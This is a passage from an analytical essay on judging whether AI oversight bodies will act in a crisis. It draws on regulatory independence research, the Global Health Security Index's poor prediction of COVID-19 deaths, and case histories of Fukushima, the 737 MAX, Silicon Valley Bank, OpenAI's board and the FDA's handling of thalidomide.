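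An oversight institution's budget needs protection from its own head as well as from legislators. Congress arranged for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to draw its money from the Federal Reserve, at the request of the bureau's head, so that hostile legislators couldn't cut its funding in the annual budget. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting head told the Federal Reserve that it would not take its next instalment, and ordered the staff to stop nearly all work.

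Rules of procedure show the steps in a decision but seldom how long a file waits between them. If five offices must approve an order in turn and each keeps the file for three working days, three weeks pass before the order is signed. The Broadcom order was designed as an urgent measure, yet the Commission adopted it 16 weeks after sending its objections. The pass standard allows 21 days from the incident.

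Appeals can last much longer than the emergency. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, a court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Commission lost its own appeal in 2024. In a hard case, what happens during the appeal matters more than the final judgment. A challenge to an EU decision doesn't suspend it automatically, but a judge can order a suspension, and a developer about to lose a market will ask for one. The usual weakness is that an oversight body is too cautious to use its powers. If it expects to lose in court, it may settle for a weak promise, and its records will then show no defeats.

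### Formal and actual independence

Independence, the audit's fourth question, is the hardest to judge from documents. The law sets out formal independence, meaning who appoints, dismisses and pays the people in charge, but actual independence depends on how far those people decide without following the wishes of a minister or a company. OpenAI's board had full formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated less than a week after it did so.

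Economists have compared legal and actual independence in central banks, which leave good records of both. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published a comparison of up to 72 countries. They scored the law governing each bank and counted how often its governor changed. In industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, the law made no visible difference, but frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation. Argentina's governors had a four-year legal term but lasted about one year on average, because by custom they offered to resign when the government or even the finance minister changed.

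Turnover is also an imperfect measure, since a governor who always obliges the minister may stay for decades. An auditor can improve on it by comparing the dates when heads left with the dates of the body's disputes. A departure a month after the head refused a minister's request is much more informative than a retirement in a quiet year.

Research on regulators is mixed on how much legal independence helps make them independent in practice. Martino Maggetti concluded in 2007 that it was neither necessary nor sufficient among the European regulators he compared. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found in 2013 that regulators with stronger legal protection did tend to be more independent in practice. But in a 2016 study of about 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 West European countries, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to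 be appointed where the law made the regulator more independent. Ministers who can't give a regulator orders have more reason to appoint a head who will do what they want without being told.

A good statute seems to help somewhat, but the auditor must also look at who holds the posts. Many AI bodies lack even a statute. Ministers set up the British institute without legislation, and Rost recounts that within 15 months they had renamed it and narrowed its mandate towards national security. They may have had good reasons, but they could do the same if the institute issued an unwelcome warning.

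### A readiness score just before a pandemic

Even a careful audit helps predict performance only if bodies that do well in it also do well in a hard case. An audit's predictive validity is how closely its results match later performance. Too few AI oversight bodies have faced hard cases for anyone to measure this. The best natural experiment comes from public health, where researchers had audited nearly every country just before a pandemic began.

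The Global Health Security Index, made by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, appeared in October 2019, weeks before COVID-19 began to spread. It is a readiness score, meaning it rates countries on their laws, plans, staff and equipment instead of their performance. Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The average was about 40. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

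If the scores had predictive validity, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths. Researchers usually measure this relation with a correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. Here a negative correlation would support the index, zero would mean no relation, and a positive correlation would mean that higher-scoring countries tended to have more deaths.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, by their cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, came first. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th, and the Netherlands, third in the world on the index, came last. The correlation between the readiness and performance rankings was −0.41. It would have been positive if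 better-prepared countries had tended to perform better. However, the performance ranking was crude. A quarter of it depended on recovery rates, and New Zealand's was listed as 124%, which is impossible.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested the index alongside a similar World Health Organization (WHO) assessment. Neither predicted well how quickly a country found its first case. Countries with more infected travellers arriving from China found one sooner, whatever their score. Once the researchers allowed for other differences, neither score predicted deaths up to 1 July 2020. Each extra percentage point of the population aged over 65 was associated with about 10% more deaths.

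Later studies were less one-sided but still disagreed. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies that compared countries' scores with deaths. Seven found more deaths in higher-scoring countries, three found no relation and three found fewer deaths. One study is counted twice because it reported opposite results for different stages of the pandemic.

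### Why the answer changed

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the scores of 20 European countries with their deaths per head at four dates and found that the result depended heavily on the date. The correlation was +0.52 in July 2020, had disappeared by the end of that year, was −0.55 in July 2021 and reached −0.71 by the end of 2021. The scores stayed the same throughout, but the virus struck countries at different times and with different force. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the fewest deaths per head in the first summer and some of the most a year later.

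Goldschmidt compares the early verdicts to praising the defences of a castle that nobody has seriously attacked. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI regulator. It might look excellent on Day 21, when the model is off the market, and very poor on Day 90, when it has given in to the developer's lawyers. The pass standard avoids this by fixing the dates in advance.

Goldschmidt also found that national income per head predicted excess deaths about as well as the index did (correlations of −0.71 and −0.69). Excess deaths are those above the number expected from earlier years, so they include people whom no doctor diagnosed. The index's 140 questions may therefore mainly measure how rich a country is, which a single figure from the national accounts already shows.

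The early data had also favoured badly prepared countries because those countries missed many of their COVID-19 deaths and had younger populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusts for these two factors one at a time. Before adjustment, a 10% higher preparedness score went with 3% more reported deaths per head 300 days after a country's first case. Correcting for missing deaths changed this to 7% fewer deaths, and also adjusting for age changed it to 10% fewer. Only the last result was distinguishable from no effect, and only just. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, similarly attributed most of the paradox to oversimplified analysis, misclassified deaths, and older populations and earlier outbreaks in countries with high scores.

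The most favourable large study is *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023). They used estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died there if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The correlation with the index was +0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39, in the expected direction, after it.

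The table shows the results for the whole index and some of its parts. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two countries picked at random, the one with the higher score had the lower adjusted death rate. This assumes that both measures follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Part of the index | Correlation with adjusted deaths | Chance that the higher scorer did better |
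|---|---|---|
| Whole index | −0.39 | 63% |
| Risk environment (politics, society, infrastructure) | −0.59 | 70% |
| Government effectiveness, within risk environment | −0.60 | 71% |
| Public confidence in government, within risk environment | −0.37 | 62% |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 | 59% |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | 54% |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 | 51% |

The index as a whole is a weak guide. Its most useful part measures whether a government generally carries out its policies, which was more informative than what the government had prepared for an epidemic. This matters when auditing AI bodies because legal powers and staff numbers are easy to count, while most checklists omit the general competence of the government behind the body.

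Even this result depends on which death estimates are right. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from WHO and *The Economist* instead of those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, the correlation with the overall index disappeared, and only the risk environment score was still associated with fewer deaths. In countries scoring below 40, the Seattle estimates were generally two to three times WHO's. Many of these countries have no reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. If a model assumes that poor or badly governed countries lose more people, a correlation with an index that also measures poverty and government will partly reflect that assumption. Three of the study's eight authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index, though the study reports the unfavourable results.

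In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used data from the same Seattle institute for 177 countries. They studied infections separately from deaths per infection, and adjusted for many more differences between countries, including altitude, climate, body weight and income. They found no meaningful relation between either outcome and any of their measures of preparedness. Greater trust and less corruption were associated with fewer infections. If this relation is causal, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%. But it is far from certain that the relation is causal, because trusting societies differ from others in many ways.

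The newest test may help reconcile some of these findings. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoids much of the guesswork. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But among advanced economies alone, and among emerging ones alone, the relation was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. The index helped distinguish rich countries from poorer ones but was little help in comparing rich countries with each other, as someone comparing the AI institutes of Britain, Japan and Canada must do.

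### "Necessary, but not sufficient"

In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) defend readiness scores against these criticisms, partly by questioning the evidence. They argue that death counts differ in quality, that a single total hides what happened at different stages, and that comparing countries at one moment is a poor way to judge policies that changed every month. These objections are fair, and Goldschmidt's shifting correlations support them.

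Their main argument is that the scores are meant to find gaps in capacities that are "necessary, but not sufficient" for a good response, so that governments know what to fix and donors know what to fund. The scores leave out much of what decides the outcome, such as political leadership and trust, partly because countries can't hold one another accountable for the quality of their leaders. On this view, the scores can be useful even if they don't predict which countries will respond well.

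This argument supports using the scores as a list of gaps to fix. But the scores should still predict outcomes to some extent, because calling a capacity necessary implies that countries without it will do badly. If the hotels a fire inspector rated worst regularly suffered the least fire damage, the inspector would have to explain why. The index's makers also labelled its top countries "most prepared", and when Ledesma and colleagues found a favourable relation between scores and outcomes, they announced on the GHS Index website that the scores had been instrumental in linking preparedness to lower mortality. It is hard to justify treating outcomes as a test of the index only when they are favourable.

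The claim of necessity can be checked against individual countries. In the 2019 index, New Zealand ranked 107th in the world for early detection and reporting, with 36.7 points out of 100, and Iceland ranked 104th. Yet Abbey and colleagues ranked them first and seventh of 36 countries for their early performance, and in Ledesma's longer study both were among the rich countries with the lowest adjusted deaths. Either the capacities in that part of the index were not necessary, or the two countries had them and the public documents did not show it.

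Another possibility is that New Zealand found a substitute. It closed its border and set out to eliminate the virus, which made some weaknesses matter less. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared five places that clearly chose elimination (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) with 188 others. After adjustment for age, the five had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected over 2020 and 2021, while the others had 166.5 more. Four of the five are islands, and islands did better in general, so the strategy can't explain the whole difference. Governments also chose elimination during the crisis, so no document from October 2019 could have shown that choice.

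Stoto and colleagues welcome Ledesma and colleagues' finding about the risk environment as a sign that the index measures resilience as well as preparedness. They don't mention that the overall relation disappeared when other estimates of deaths were used. They also say the finding controls for the index's other components, but Ledesma and colleagues analysed each component separately, so it is unclear how much government effectiveness adds once a country's other strengths are known.

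A donor can reasonably ignore leadership, because money can't buy it. But a legislator deciding whether to rely on an AI regulator most needs to know whether its head will sign the order, and the defence doesn't address that.

### Ruling a body out

An audit can still settle some cases, more by logic than by statistics. If a body must bar a model to pass and no law allows it to, it will fail however brave its staff are. But having all the powers it needs doesn't show that a body will pass, because it may never use them.

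Some invented figures show how uneven the two results are. Suppose that 95% of strong bodies pass a design audit, and that 60% of weak ones also pass because laws and posts are fairly easy to create. From a starting estimate of 50%:

pass: 0.95 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.58, so the probability that the body is strong rises to 61%  
fail: 0.05 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.13, so the probability falls to 11%

A pass raises the estimate by 11 percentage points and a fail lowers it by 39. A fail lowers it that much only because almost no strong body lacks what the audit checks, and New Zealand is a reason to be careful about that assumption. If 30% of strong bodies and 40% of weak ones lacked some item on the checklist, its absence would lower the estimate only from 50% to 43%. Before ruling a body out, the auditor should therefore look for another way it could meet the standard. A regulator without the power to inspect a model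 might get the logs from the victim of an intrusion, or rely on a data protection authority's powers. If neither route would work by the deadline, the missing inspection power is a real gap.

For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't combine the six answers into one score. A body with 90 points on each of five questions and none on the power to compel would average a respectable 75, but it couldn't enforce any order. It is better to report the weakest answer first, along with the step of the pass standard that this weakness would prevent.

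A pass tells an auditor more if the body must prove it has used its powers as well as supply documents. For example, it might have to show that it has enforced an order, that its staff have finished an evaluation without the developer's help, and that its head has stayed in office after a public dispute. If 70% of strong bodies and 20% of weak ones could show all this, a pass would raise the estimated probability that a body is strong from 50% to 78%. A fail would lower it only to 27%, because a strong new body may not yet have had the chance to do these things. The example network could offer its evaluations but no dispute, so a fair auditor would record the last item as untested and leave the estimate of its courage unchanged.

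## How regulators looked before their first hard case

A design audit can't show whether the head of an oversight body will sign the order in a hard case. Regulators in other industries have faced that decision, and official inquiries have published much of what happened inside them. Someone assessing an AI oversight body can use these histories to check whether anything visible beforehand distinguished the regulators that failed from those that held firm.

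The histories are easy to misread because the reader knows how they end. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them the outcome, then asked them to estimate its probability as if they didn't know it. They gave it a higher probability than students who hadn't been told. Inquiries face a similar risk, because their staff search thousands of pages for a memo in which someone predicted the disaster and have no reason to collect predictions of disasters that never happened.

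### Asking about the day before

One safeguard is to choose a date just before the crisis and ask the same questions about each body as it stood then: what it had done routinely, what informed outsiders thought of it, and what warning signs they could have found. The judge should answer these before asking which of the five steps (notice, assess, decide, act, hold) failed.

Some of the evidence was public before the regulator's first hard case, some existed but was confidential, and some appeared only afterwards. A legislator judging an AI body today has only the public kind, plus any confidential papers a ministry can obtain. A warning sign that investigators found by subpoena is therefore useful mainly for suggesting which papers to request.

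### Japan's nuclear regulator

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 and three of the plant's reactors melted down. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) gives the best picture of NISA before the accident. At the Japanese government's request, ten experts from nine countries spent six days in Japan in June 2007, interviewing officials and watching an inspection.

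The reviewers found a busy and well-organised agency. It had grown to about 350 people since 2001, with another 460 at a technical support body, and it had thoroughly investigated major incidents. They called it "effectively independent" of the office that promoted nuclear power, although both belonged to the same ministry. They thought its programme for managing relations with industry and the public reflected best practice. The bodies that reviewed licence applications had never disagreed about any of them.

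The same document contains most of the warning signs. Japanese law set no requirements for accidents worse than those the plants' designers had planned for, because officials considered the plants safe enough. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily. Inspectors could enter a plant at any time but could inspect it only at times fixed by law, and they sometimes relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" to do more. NISA clearly had the power to shut a plant with faulty equipment, but it was unclear whether it could shut one that was badly run. Its staff changed jobs every two or three years. Operators had falsified data and concealed incidents, and the industry was slow to learn from foreign accidents until something similar happened in Japan.

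The reviewers recorded most of these points as recommendations or milder suggestions, among many compliments. They also had the impression that NISA tended to "direct and overrule" operators instead of listening to them, and suggested building more trust. A reader in 2010 might have worried that the regulator was too hard on the industry, but the later inquiries found the opposite. The mission's eight subjects did not include emergency response.

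NISA had the information it needed to notice the danger. In June 2009 a geologist, Yukinobu Okamura, asked at one of its expert panels why the assessment of Fukushima by its operator, TEPCO, ignored a huge tsunami that had struck the same coast in the year 869. NISA let TEPCO go on studying the question. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant, which was prepared for 5.7 metres, but it didn't give NISA its high estimates until 7 March 2011. According to the Japanese parliament's inquiry, TEPCO's final report on earthquake safety was due in June 2009, but the company had privately postponed it until 2016. NISA never made TEPCO settle the question, so the failure began at the assessment and decision steps.

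The staffing problem mattered during the accident. NISA's head was an economics graduate who had risen through the ministry, and he couldn't answer the prime minister's technical questions. The reviewers had suggested changing how senior managers were rotated. They had also recommended that inspectors be free to inspect at any time, and in 2016 a Japanese regulator admitted that the country had never acted on this. Anyone could have checked in 2010 whether Japan had carried out the 2007 recommendations, and the answer would have been more useful than the praise.

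*Lessons From Fukushima* compares four inquiries into the disaster, whose sponsors deeply distrusted one another. The inquiries still mostly agreed that oversight had been weak and preparation poor, although TEPCO's report differed on some points. Political bias is less likely to explain agreement between rivals, but hindsight still could, since all four inquiries took place after the tsunami.

### The US aviation regulator and the 737 MAX

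The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had handled many crises since 1958, so the Boeing 737 MAX was not its first hard case. But on 28 October 2018, the day before the first MAX crash, its routine record was among the best of any regulator in the world. Accidents had killed only one passenger on a scheduled American airline since February 2009. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Reliable Model for Determining the Number of Flight Standards* (2013) called the airlines' safety record "remarkable", even though it found that the FAA could not work out how many inspectors it needed.

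The record was weak evidence of how well the FAA would examine a new design, because most of the aircraft flying in those years had been certified long before. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, whom it authorised to act on its behalf, for much of that work. In October 2015 the inspector general reported, in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, that the agency had no comprehensive way of deciding how many people it needed to supervise this delegated work. Congress still passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more, three weeks before the first crash.

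The two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people. In both, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single faulty sensor. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them to the FAA. The committee's staff also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

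Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The inspector general largely agreed in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, finding that they had followed the established process. But the assessment step had failed, because the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, until after the first crash.

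The FAA then failed at the decision step. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure for regaining control. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Because those crashes would be spread over several decades, there seemed to be time for Boeing to rewrite the software, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. The second crash happened on 10 March 2019. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

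Some of the most quoted evidence can't show how the agency looked beforehand. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report them. But the draft is dated February 2020, after months of hearings and news coverage, and the same staff might have answered differently in 2018. The House report is also the work of one party's staff. Its main criticisms get some support from the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, whose investigators concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. They added that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review, so the official record may be incomplete.

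### The Federal Reserve and Silicon Valley Bank

On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, and regulators closed it the next morning. The Federal Reserve supervised the bank. By the simplest measure, the Federal Reserve's routine record had looked perfect, since no American bank had failed in 2021 or 2022. Silicon Valley Bank's auditor had approved its accounts two weeks before the collapse, and *Forbes* had just named it one of America's best banks for the fifth year running.

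The bank's main weakness was public. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its accounts for September 2022 showed unrealised losses about as large as its equity. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money. A few investors and journalists pointed this out.

In April 2023 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, published a review of the supervisors' confidential papers on Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had rated its governance as deficient in the summer of 2022 and started to prepare an agreement requiring it to improve, but they still hadn't finished the agreement seven months later. They had also been slow to see how serious the bank's interest-rate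 risk was. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting.

The Federal Reserve noticed many of the problems, underestimated the worst one, and failed to decide in time. Publishing the 31 findings in 2022 might have made it look vigilant. A better measure is how long each finding had been open and what happened to the bank when it missed a deadline.

Barr's review has a weakness, because he was judging his own institution and blamed policies his predecessor had introduced. Another Federal Reserve governor, Michelle Bowman, disputed that those policies were to blame. But the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, separately concluded that supervisors had found problems and failed to escalate them.

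### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board had almost no public record before November 2023. Outsiders mostly judged it by its legal structure, in which a non-profit board controlled the business and owed nothing to investors. Altman encouraged this view by telling an interviewer in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important.

Several warning signs were public on 16 November 2023, the day before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Three directors had left that year and the board had not replaced them. Three of the remaining six, including Altman, worked for the company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, and employees were preparing to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, so almost everyone with money at stake had a reason to oppose a sudden dismissal.

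Other signs emerged later. Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, testified in 2025 that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. The board depended on executives for information about those same executives, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's employees.

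As the first section described, the board decided and acted but could not sustain its decision. A law firm, WilmerHale, reviewed the events for the company's new directors. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its authority but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or notice to the main people affected, and had not expected to destabilise the company. According to the same summary, Altman's conduct did not require his removal. No public authority has held an inquiry like those into Fukushima or the MAX, so the evidence is thinner than in the other cases, and most of it comes from people who took a side.

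In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the Safety and Security Committee would belong to the foundation and could halt a release. The committee's chairman sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

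These changes help with the fifth step, because an attorney general who has accepted a written commitment can intervene if executives ignore it. But the two boards share most of their members, and the staff and investors who forced Altman's return still have a large financial interest in what the company releases.

### The drug that the FDA did not approve

In 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looked much worse than any of these bodies did just before their first hard cases. In May the head of its antibiotics division resigned after Senate investigators revealed that he had earned about $287,000 from journals that depended on the drug industry. In June a former reviewer, Barbara Moulton, told senators that the agency was failing to protect the public. The FDA had only about a dozen doctors to review new drugs.

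In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the law of the time, Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, so the 60 days began again each time Merrell resubmitted it. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal linking the drug to nerve damage, and in May she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell's representatives contacted her or her superiors about 50 times, but her superiors supported her.

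In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug injured about 10,000 children worldwide. Seventeen of them were born in the United States, partly because Merrell had given some 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for trials, which the law hardly regulated at the time. The FDA did not make a serious effort to trace the tablets until the summer of 1962. It had done very well at assessing the application, deciding on it and holding firm, but had been slow to notice and act on what was happening outside the application.

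The result was only partly luck. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects, but she knew that important evidence was missing and refused to approve the drug without it. That was good conduct whatever the drug turned out to do. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that FDA reviewers had been developing this way of working through the 1950s, so she was not a lone heroine.

She also had an easier task than the other regulators. To keep thalidomide off the market, she only had to send another letter, and no patient was relying on a prescription. The FDA did much worse with MER/29, a cholesterol drug from the same company, which it had approved in April 1960 based on falsified animal data. By late 1961, some FDA staff wanted the drug withdrawn because patients were suffering cataracts and other harm, but it stayed on sale until April 1962. It was withdrawn after an FDA inspector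 heard about the falsified data from a man in his carpool, whose wife had been a technician at Merrell.

The FDA had the same culture and much the same staff in both cases. The difference was that one drug was waiting for approval and the other was already on sale. AI regulators will often be in the second, harder position. Developers of general-purpose models don't need the EU AI Office's approval before a release, so the pass standard requires the Office to remove a model that businesses already use.

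### Signs that recur

The table compares the five bodies as they stood on the day before. The FDA column refers to thalidomide.

| Sign | NISA | FAA | Federal Reserve | OpenAI's board | FDA (held firm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on the firm's own assessments | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Promoted the industry, or shared a home with those who did | Yes | Mostly ended in 1996 | No | Yes | No |
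| Left important findings unresolved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Had never used its strongest power | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Had a good reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every regulator compared here relied on the firm's own assessments, including the one that succeeded. The FDA ran no trials of thalidomide and judged it on Merrell's studies, but Kelsey could refuse to proceed until the company supplied better ones. Anyone judging an AI institute that depends on developers' test results should therefore ask what happens when the results are poor. The dependence is much more dangerous if the model goes on sale anyway.

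A duty to promote the industry fits the cases a little better. NISA's ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear power, while the FDA had no such double role. But FAA managers still sided with Boeing two decades after Congress largely removed the agency's duty to promote aviation in 1996, so changing the statute evidently doesn't end the habit of favoring the industry.

Findings that nobody escalated are the most promising sign, but also the one hindsight distorts most. Large regulators have thousands of open findings, most of which never lead to a disaster. Okamura's question about the tsunami stands out now because of what followed. To judge a regulator fairly by this sign, someone would have to count all its serious findings, measure how long each stayed open, and compare the results with those of a similar regulator.

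Three of these regulators had used their powers before they failed, so the cases hardly support the common belief that regulators fail because they have never done so. In 2002 the Japanese authorities ordered a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi itself to shut for a year because TEPCO had falsified a safety test. In 2018 the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing. In January 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery failures, though nobody had died and the cause was still unknown. The FAA still hesitated to ground the MAX, a very similar case involving the same company.

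Someone who knows the outcomes can always adjust a definition until it fits five cases. Here, counting only orders from the previous five years would exclude all three and make the sign fit. The adjusted sign would still have to work on cases that weren't used to design it.

In every case, the regulator performed contrary to its reputation. This suggests that praise from industry, rating agencies or visiting experts deserves little weight unless they have seen the regulator handle a dispute. It probably doesn't mean that a scandal improves a regulator, though the Senate's attention in 1960 may have made the FDA's managers more willing to support a cautious reviewer.

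### Why failures alone mislead

Four of these five cases are failures. Adding more failures, such as the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or British pandemic planning, would not show how common a warning sign is among regulators that perform well.

Suppose researchers found that 80% of failed regulators had relied on firms' own assessments. That sounds damning, but if 60% of successful regulators had done so too, then:

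0.80 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.33

The sign is only 1.33 times as likely in a regulator that fails as in one that succeeds. If a judge gives the example network a 50% chance of being strong and then finds the sign, the estimate falls only to 43%. Someone who had studied only failures might guess that perhaps 10% of successful regulators show the sign, which would make the ratio 8 and lower the estimate to 11%. Not finding the sign would be more informative than finding it. Only 20% of failed regulators lack it, compared with 40% of successful ones, so its absence would raise the estimate from 50% to 67%.

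Five cases are also too few to estimate such percentages. The same reasoning applies here as for the failure rate after 24 clean rounds. Even if a sign appeared in all four failures, and the four were a random sample, it might be present in as few as 47% of all failures (0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47). With only one success, there is almost no limit on how common the sign could be among successes.

### What a fair sample would need

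A fair study would select cases by the danger the regulator faced, before looking at how it responded. It might include every bank whose unrealised losses exceeded its equity, or every aircraft type with two similar control failures in a year. Researchers would then record the warning signs from documents written before the crisis, ideally without knowing the outcome, and judge each regulator against a standard fixed in advance. To reliably tell a sign present in 80% of failures and 60% of successes from one equally common in both, they would need about 80 of each.

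Successes are hard to find because a prevented disaster leaves little evidence. Kelsey's refusal became famous only because other countries had sold the drug, which showed what she had prevented.

One way around this is to study many regulators facing the same danger. Canada approved thalidomide and left it on sale until March 1962, three months after West Germany had withdrawn it. The financial crisis of 2007–08 tested bank supervisors similarly. Donato Masciandaro, Rosaria Vera Pansini and Marc Quintyn (2011) compared countries' supervisory arrangements with how well their economies withstood the crisis. Countries whose supervisors scored better on independence and accountability tended to do worse, the same pattern as in the early pandemic studies. This doesn't show that independence is harmful, because rich countries had both better scores and more exposure to the crisis, and economic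 growth depends on many things besides supervision.

Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2011) studied individual banks instead of whole economies. They compared data on more than 3,000 banks with assessments of how well supervisors in 86 countries complied with the international principles for banking supervision. Neither overall compliance nor compliance with any single part of the principles was reliably associated with safer banks. Their sample included both good and bad outcomes, which avoids selecting on failure, but they measured banks' ordinary riskiness, not how supervisors behaved in a confrontation.

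The cleanest comparison comes from American banks with state charters. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of them on a fixed schedule, so neither can choose the easier cases. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were most lenient relative to federal supervisors.

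These examinations were routine, but supervisors could still displease a bank, and how often they did so was related to later failures. AI testing institutes could produce similar evidence if two of them separately examined the same models and published their conclusions before comparing notes. An institute that repeatedly found fewer problems than its partner would have to explain why, possibly years before either faced a hard case.

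## Stress tests and what a pass means

The histories of other regulators become available only after something has gone wrong, but a stress test can provide evidence earlier. It is a calculation or trial that applies a fixed, severe load to an organisation to see whether it copes. Cardiologists do this when they put a patient on a treadmill and keep raising the speed. A design audit of a regulator, like a blood sample from a heart patient, provides some evidence but doesn't test performance under load.

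### Testing the firm and testing the supervisor

Financial regulators have mostly stress tested the firms they supervise. The Federal Reserve estimates how much capital the largest American banks would lose in a deep recession, and a bank that would lose too much has to hold more. The results are evidence about the banks, but they don't show how quickly the Federal Reserve would act if one were failing. It acted too slowly with Silicon Valley Bank. The example network's joint rounds have the same limit, because they stress the models while the network does its ordinary work.

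The legal scholar Van Loo, in *Stress Testing Governance* (2022), argues that governments should stress-test their own agencies too. He counts role-played crises as stress tests, including the American exercises Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion. He reasons that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, so officials neglect disasters they have never lived through. A near miss may even reassure them. NASA saw foam break off the space shuttle's fuel tank on several flights that landed safely, and came to regard it as less dangerous. In 2003 a piece of foam punctured Columbia's wing, and seven astronauts died. Congress makes large banks take stress tests partly because it doesn't trust bankers to think about such events unprompted, and Van Loo sees no reason to trust the heads of agencies more.

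He finds four faults in how agencies test themselves: they seldom publish the results, they let few outsiders design or mark the tests, their scenarios are too mild, and they take part only if they want to.

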